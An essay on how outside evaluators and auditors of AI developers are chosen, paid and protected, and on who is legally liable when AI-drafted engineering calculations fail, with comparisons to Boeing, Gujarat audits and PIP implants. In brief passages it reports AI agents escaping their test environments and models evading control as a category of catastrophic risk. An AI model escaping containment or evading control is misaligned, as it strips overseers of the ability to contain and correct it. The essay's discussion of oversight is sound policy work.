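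An AI evaluator depends on the company for access as well as money. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". METR also said that the risk of discouraging future invitations had affected some judgment calls in its Hugging Face report. Evaluators paid from a central pool would still have this reason to be careful unless they also had a right of access.

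### The Boeing 737 MAX

Government appointment doesn't guarantee independence, as the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but according to Good Morning America, Congress requires it to delegate part of the work to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees therefore check Boeing's work as the FAA's authorised representatives. The argument for this arrangement is that these engineers know the aircraft better than an outside inspector could, and that the FAA would struggle to employ enough engineers to replace them.

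Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a failed sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five factors the committee identified: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight.

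"Conflicted representation" refers to the authorised representatives. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee documented several cases in which they failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, for instance, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not report them to the FAA, and the design changes that followed were inadequate.

Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. If the FAA had treated MCAS as a new function, it might have required simulator training for pilots, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. CBS News quotes the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, as saying that Boeing gave the FAA a massive amount of data but never pointed out that MCAS was new.

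FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), quotes the report's phrase "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, but a later Senate Commerce Committee document that drew on whistleblowers described similar problems, including managers who ignored warnings from specialist engineers. According to that document, the FAA was still investigating undue pressure on the representatives.

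An outside inspector might have reported the concern that the representative kept inside Boeing in 2016, but that would have helped only if the FAA's managers had listened. The committee also found that the aircraft had complied with the rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," DeFazio said. Even an independent auditor would have approved the aircraft if they had checked only for compliance.

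### Arrangements for auditing AI companies

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0 and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the audited party pays gets 2. An organisation that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for independence, for evidence, and for how little the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit. An auditor with a 3 for independence who relies on the company's own logs therefore gets a 1 overall.

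**Auditors that the company hires** score 2. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, argues that developers can choose the timing and depth of assessments most likely to produce meaningful results. This is plausible, because a company knows when a model is ready for testing. Hiring auditors this way also needs no new law. But companies may shop for a lenient auditor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares this in the Jefferson Public Radio article with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two rating agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most where the issuer-paid agency probably had the most business at stake.

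Developers now prefer embedded evaluators. Apollo Research, which does this work, makes the strongest case for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo says this could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

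In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. They have kept the promise to different degrees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The French technology site Clubic, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them.

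OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks on site from early December, examining OpenAI's own tests of how models behave.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
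|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator may publish | Its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices, with no veto for Anthropic | Its own report, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| If the evaluator objects to a redaction | It can say publicly that the cuts are excessive | It can say publicly that they affected its conclusions, and can appeal to OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

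Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies computing power and workspace, must approve each member of Transluce's team, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Because Transluce has no enforceable rights, it doesn't reach grade 3 under Ghanem and Al-Bander's definitions. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is a useful safeguard because the publicity gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

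Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

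Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work. His blog also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but readers of its findings should still know about OpenAI's reported interest.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. Working closely with a company may also weaken an evaluator's judgment. Duflo and colleagues mention psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became more honest when their incentives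 changed, but they spent about three days a year at each factory, not several months in the same office.

**Government institutes** could have legal powers and don't need the companies' business. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed framework for frontier AI, suggests that with roughly five leading developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. The framework would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, before release. However, the center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so an understaffed center would provide little protection.

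Current US arrangements are weaker still. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an executive order of June 2026 invites companies to submit unreleased models for federal review but forbids mandatory licensing. According to a policy proposal in the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the order makes the same body write the standards and verify models against them, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. The proposal would use federally funded research centres as third-party assessors.

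Under **pooled funding**, companies and perhaps governments would pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. Siegel-Singh recommends it, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* uses as its model Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which date from the age of steam boilers, and calls for similar institutions before the first disaster. With a pool, companies no longer pay their evaluators directly, but the evaluators still depend on them for access. If the contributing companies also govern the fund, they could collectively choose lenient evaluators, just as each could have done alone.

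Random assignment is the only one of these arrangements supported by experimental evidence, but that evidence comes from a package that also included central payment and back-checks. It would work best for firms like the consultancy, because there are many of them. For frontier developers, the shortage of evaluators makes a full lottery impractical. A public body could still choose the evaluator from a qualified list and randomly select findings for a second organisation to check. The company would then not choose its own evaluator, and the evaluator would still have the right expertise.

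### Accreditation, cooling-off periods and protection

Accreditation is a check on the auditors. Certification bodies audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and issue certificates. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these bodies, including competence and impartiality. A national accreditation body assesses them against those requirements and can withdraw accreditation from any that fall short.

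An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, so the consultancy could hold one and still issue 75 unsafe calculations a year. The client also still chooses and pays the certification body. Gujarat also certified its auditors and could decertify them, but about 29% of readings were false until somebody began repeating a sample of the measurements. An accreditation body should therefore do some back-checks itself, as well as inspect the auditor's procedures and qualifications.

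Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several tiers and specialist endorsements, overseen by an "auditor of auditors". They would model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress set up in 2002 to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Congress left mandatory rotation of auditors out of that reform, although three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of it. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the proposals would bring their employers both work and more supervision.

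A cooling-off period is a minimum gap between working for a company and auditing it. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions, because an evaluator who hopes to join the company next year has a reason to judge it leniently. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Long gaps would worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators, so disclosure alone may have to suffice for minor ties.

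More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in the autumn of 2026 calling for industry standards. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, and companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Having several groups is a modest substitute for back-checks, because if one group softens a finding, another may report it.

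Evaluators also need legal protection. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break its terms of use, and a company could sue over an unwelcome report. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are promises or laws that shield good-faith testers from legal action if they follow established practice.

Employees who talk to evaluators need protection too. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the evaluators, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with bad news might well keep quiet as a result. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but such a request doesn't help an employee who wants to remain anonymous. The whistleblowers in the Boeing case described warnings that their managers had heard and ignored, and an auditor can't get that kind of information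 through managers.

The consultancy's auditor should therefore choose which engineers to interview, speak to them without the project manager in the room, and leave their names out of the report.

### Audits without the power to compel change

In a September 2026 paper, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warns of capture, in which companies gain influence over their auditors. It also warns of "regulatory moats", requirements that protect large companies because smaller competitors can't afford them. Such moats are a real risk if lawmakers extend audits beyond the leading developers, since even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance costs at least $300,000. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the paper also criticizes industry proposals for concentrating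 on catastrophic risk, which may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Apollo Research partly agrees. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

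The Gujarat experiment partly supports this view, since the factories that cleaned up most were the ones that faced the harshest penalties. It can't show what honest audits would have achieved without those penalties, because every factory faced the same regulator. Publicity may have some effect by itself. METR's reports have no legal force, but outside evaluators' work has made the public more aware of the risks, which puts pressure on companies and lawmakers.

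Making audits compulsory could weaken them in a different way. Matt O'Shaughnessy, also of CDT, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may test their models only to reassure the public, and says that strong legal requirements can prevent this. In Gujarat the audits were compulsory before and after the reform, but most of the reports became honest only after it. So compulsion alone doesn't make an audit honest, but compulsory audits can be honest if somebody checks the auditors.

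OpenAI supports a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. That support partly rebuts the charge that the companies want only voluntary scrutiny. But the rule could still protect large companies from competition, since they can bear its cost more easily than smaller rivals.

The consultancy's auditor cannot stop a drawing from leaving the office, but the contractor can refuse to build. If its contract with the consultancy said that it would accept and pay for only those joints covered by a current audit opinion, the consultancy would have to install the recalculation program or lose the work.

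## Which laws require audits, and who is liable when they fail

A contractor can require an audit in its contract with the consultancy, but none of the new AI laws requires one for such contracts. The American audit laws apply to companies that develop the most capable models. Firms that use those models for technical work remain under older rules, such as professional licensing and the medicines regulations that the FDA applied to Purolea. If an AI-drafted joint fails, a court will mostly apply the ordinary law of negligence, contract and product liability.

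### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual outside audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, written for the law firm Skadden). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028 these companies must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that they have complied.

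The company still chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has a right to see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted, but the company may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish a redacted copy of the signed report within 30 days.

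The audit mainly tests whether the company follows its own framework, so a company with lax risk thresholds could pass. A company that misses an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a moderate audit costs $1 million or more, so a first fine could cost less than such an audit.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. It must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A floor collapse that killed 60 people because of a wrong bolt calculation would fall outside this definition.

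Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The law gives injured people no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact.

### California

California passed two audit laws in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

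SB 813's effect on lawsuits shrank as the bill went through the legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The enacted version seems the best of the three, because immunity would have given developers a strong reason to look for lenient certifiers.

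The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. The rules for registered auditors are stricter than those in Illinois:

- They may not audit a system they helped to build.
- They may not assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the company in the previous 12 months.
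- Their report must list its limitations, including gaps in the access they had.
- They must keep the supporting evidence for ten years.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final text bars them only during the audit.

A covered audit examines the internal controls around an AI system that are needed to comply with state law. Recalculating joints against a design code would probably not qualify.

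Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the verification criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry. The order also asked for advice on placing auditors inside developers' offices, outside checks of safety filings, and an independently tested emergency shutdown.

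*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November, and *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Mandatory testing would need new legislation and would reverse the choice the legislature made two months earlier in SB 813.

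### Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

A binding federal rule is still only a proposal. The FRONTIER Act, which two House Republicans proposed on 23 July, would set uniform national standards for independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

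Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to tell it about an imminent catastrophic risk. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. The bill would override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

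Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to press for safety rules, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because the White House remains Republican. Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced.

A federal law might also displace the Illinois audit requirement. Even if none does, Illinois will let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard, but only if that standard includes an equivalent outside audit.

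### When EU companies may assess themselves

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or starts using a "high-risk" AI system. For most of the uses on its high-risk list, such as sorting job applicants or scoring creditworthiness, the provider does the assessment itself. The provider checks its quality system and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

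EU law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to assess AI systems in two situations. The first is biometric identification, unless the provider has fully applied official European standards and chooses to assess itself. The second is AI inside a product that already needs outside assessment under its own safety law, as many medical devices do. The product's assessor then covers the AI requirements too.

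These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The consultancy's assistant doesn't appear to be high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that acts as a safety component in running roads or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but not AI that helps design buildings. These rules therefore don't require even a self-assessment from the consultancy.

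### The engineer and the firm

Suppose one of the roughly 69 undetected unsafe joints holds up a beam in an office building, and it gives way and the floor drops. A visitor breaks a leg, a tenant loses equipment, and the owner loses the floor and several months' rent. The examples below come mostly from English law, which has several closely related cases. The law differs in other countries, especially on financial losses.

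The visitor could sue the engineer who signed the calculation, but would have to prove that a reasonably competent engineer wouldn't have signed it and that the joint would have held if the engineer had taken proper care. The consultancy's logs could settle the first point if they showed a four-minute review of a calculation that takes 45 minutes to redo.

Engineers rarely pay such claims themselves, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work and normally has insurance, but they can still be personally liable. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the English Court of Appeal ordered an employed surveyor to compensate a house buyer who had relied on his valuation, after his employer had gone bankrupt and no longer had insurance. A consultancy can ask its clients to promise not to sue individual employees, but that promise doesn't stop an injured visitor from suing them.

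The visitor has to prove the same negligence against the consultancy, which cannot use the AI's mistake as a defence. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay.

The contractor's claim depends on what the consultancy promised. A consultant normally promises only to use reasonable skill and care, so the contractor would have to prove that the consultancy failed to use them. But if the consultancy promised in the contract that every calculation complies with Eurocode 3, the contractor only has to show that this one doesn't.

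In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held a contractor liable for a faulty design even though it had carefully followed a published international standard. The contractor had designed the foundations of an offshore wind farm, which began to fail because one equation in the standard contained a large error. It had to pay for the repairs, about €26 million, because a technical schedule in the contract required a design that would last 20 years. A consultancy that made the same kind of promise would be in the same position if it relied carefully on a faulty model.

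Contracts often cap what a consultancy owes its client. In England a consultancy can't limit its liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and a court can strike out other limits that are unreasonable. The cap applies only to the client's claims, so the consultancy could owe an injured visitor full damages but owe its client much less than the client lost.

The audit opinion increases the consultancy's legal risk. Once the auditor has reported that about 69 unsafe calculations remain undetected, a decision not to redo the rest of the calculations would be strong evidence of negligence. Some firms may therefore prefer not to know their error rate, which would be unwise because a claimant's expert could recalculate the failed joint and then ask why nobody had measured how well the reviewers were working.

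### The software supplier and the model developer

The consultancy wrote its own assistant. If it had bought one from a software company, it could try to recover what it paid the visitor and the contractor, but software contracts usually make this difficult. They typically disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, make the customer responsible for checking it, and cap liability at the past year's fees. If the consultancy pays £6,000 a year and the floor costs £2 million, the cap covers 0.3% of the loss. Model developers' standard terms are similar, so a software company would find it just as hard to pass the loss on to them.

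These terms don't bind the visitor, but the visitor would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it. No leading case has decided this for a wrong engineering calculation. The developer would argue that it had warned users to check the output and that a qualified engineer decided whether to use that output in the building's design.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. They must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces left doubt about whether software was a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national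 law by that date.

The directive makes each of these easier to prove in technically complex cases. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a likely defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can't exclude its liability by contract, and a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what it owes the injured person. A software company would therefore owe the visitor just as much if an engineer had failed to check the draft.

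The consultancy could be the defendant, because the directive treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as its manufacturer. If the consultancy put the assistant into service before the deadline, the old rules apply until someone substantially modifies the assistant. Changing the model might count as a substantial modification. The model's developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component.

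The hardest step would be proving the defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its purpose and foreseeable use. If a supplier sells an assistant for drafts that an engineer will recalculate, an occasional wrong draft may not make it defective. The supplier would have a harder time defending the assistant if it had advertised the calculations as ready to issue.

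A company could also argue that the calculation is information and not a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive covers software but not information, so courts will have to decide whether a wrong number from a language model is more like the newspaper's advice or a faulty program. A faulty program seems the more natural comparison when a firm uses the assistant as a calculating tool.

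The directive also excludes much of the loss from the collapsed floor. Only people can claim, not companies. They can claim for injury and for damaged property, unless they use the property only for work. The visitor could claim for the broken leg, but the tenant couldn't claim for its equipment, nor the owner for the lost rent.

### The auditor

The consultancy hired the auditor, so if the auditor was careless it can sue for breach of contract and recover damages up to any cap in the contract. Anyone else must also show that the auditor owed them a duty.

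English courts limit who can sue an auditor for financial losses. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a company bought shares in reliance on audited accounts that overstated profits, and sued the auditors. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty to investors at large. A duty could arise if an auditor knew that a particular person would receive the statement and rely on it for a particular kind of transaction. The consultancy's auditor knows that contractors will use the opinion to decide whether to build, so a contractor would have a better case than the investor did. Auditors try to avoid or limit this liability by stating that their report is only for the client, or by agreeing separate terms that cap their liability to anyone else who wants to rely on it.

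Physical injury can lead to a different result. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor for a ship-classification society let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank within days. The House of Lords held that the society owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was injured when it crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty. The injured visitor is more like the passenger, and the owner of the building is more like the owners of the cargo.

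The visitor would still have to prove that the auditor was careless and that a careful audit would have prevented the collapse. The auditor in the running example gave an adverse opinion and recommended redoing the 3,600 calculations outside the sample, so this claim would almost certainly fail. The claim would also be difficult if the auditor had confirmed that fewer than 5% of the year's joints were unsafe, because one collapse doesn't show that conclusion was wrong. The visitor would need to find a fault in the method, such as treating 400 drafts from 16 templates as independent.

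### The PIP breast implants

The longest dispute over whether a certifier must compensate people harmed by a certified company's products began in France. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received its implants before the French regulator exposed the fraud in 2010. PIP went into liquidation, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German body that PIP had paid to certify its quality system.

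TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. According to the facts put before the Court of Justice, it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. In that case, *Schmitt* (2017), a German patient sought €40,000. The court held that EU law, as it then stood, didn't impose a general duty on certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. Whether a certifier that failed to do so owed the patients damages depended on national law.

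National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Ms Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that the rules on certifiers do protect patients, so a careless certifier can be liable to them. In 2021, more than ten years after the fraud was discovered, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

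So a certifier can owe compensation to people it has never dealt with, but only if national law treats the certifier's duties as protecting them and they prove that it neglected those duties, for example by ignoring a warning sign. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system under a statute, but no statute covers the consultancy's audit, so the visitor would have to rely on ordinary negligence. Warning signs would still matter. An auditor who saw the four-minute review times and didn't investigate would be much more exposed to liability than one who had never had access to the logs.

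EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and to test samples. The Gujarat back-checks, which were also unannounced, suggest this reform is sensible.

### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers would end up handling most of these claims. A consultancy's most important policy is professional indemnity insurance, which covers losses caused by the firm's negligent advice or design. It often excludes liability for promises that go beyond reasonable skill and care, so a consultancy that guaranteed compliance with Eurocode 3 might have to pay for a breach itself.

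Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage that arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion for professional liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. It is unclear how many policies contain such clauses. Insurers have good reason to worry, because one faulty model update could produce the same mistake at thousands of firms, leading to claims from all of them at once.

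Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the firm did the work. A new AI exclusion at the next renewal could therefore remove cover for drafts that engineers signed years ago. These policies normally let a firm report a circumstance that might lead to a claim, and the current policy then covers any claim that follows. The consultancy should report the six known unsafe calculations and the estimate of 69 more before it renews. If it did not disclose the audit, the insurer might refuse to pay at all.

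Insurers could also require checks that the law doesn't. An insurer could refuse to cover AI-drafted calculations unless the consultancy has a current audit opinion or a program that recalculates every joint. Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered a related policy with Lloyd's underwriters since 2025. It tests a customer's model first, and the policy can pay out if the model's performance later drops.

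### Losses that nobody clearly answers for

| Loss | Most likely to pay | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor's broken leg | The consultancy or its insurer | Nobody was negligent, or the firm has closed and its cover has ended |
| The tenant's equipment | The consultancy or its insurer | The same, and the EU directive doesn't cover it |
| The owner's floor and rent | The contractor, who then claims from the consultancy | Caps on liability, or an insolvent contractor |
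| Strengthening an unsafe joint before it fails | The consultancy, if the building's owner has a contract with it | A later owner may have no contract with anyone responsible |

The last row could matter most, because the safety factors mean that most of the 69 joints will probably never collapse, but their owners will still have to pay to strengthen them. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1990), a council had approved a faulty foundation design on the advice of consulting engineers. The buyer of the house had to sell it for £35,000 less than it would otherwise have been worth, and sued the council. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the defect had injured nobody and damaged nothing except the house itself. Office owners deal with this by getting a separate promise, called a collateral warranty, from each designer. A later law protects homeowners in England, but an office owner without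 a warranty may have to bear the cost.

Some injuries may happen without anyone being negligent. If the drawing omitted the gap because of an understandable misprint, and the engineer properly checked the draft against it, there may be nobody to sue. In the EU, an injured person could claim from the maker of a defective assistant even if nobody was negligent, but an assistant that used the dimension on the drawing isn't defective. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

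Errors spread thinly across many firms could cause the largest uncovered loss. Suppose a model update adds one unsafe joint per thousand calculations at 500 consultancies that each issue 4,000 calculations a year. That would be 2,000 more unsafe joints a year, but only four at each firm, too few for any of them to notice from its own records. Even if somebody traced the errors to the update, the developer's contracts would limit each firm's claim to about a year's fees, and the building owners have no contract with the developer. The Illinois audit wouldn't cover the update either, because unsafe joints aren't among the risks it examines.
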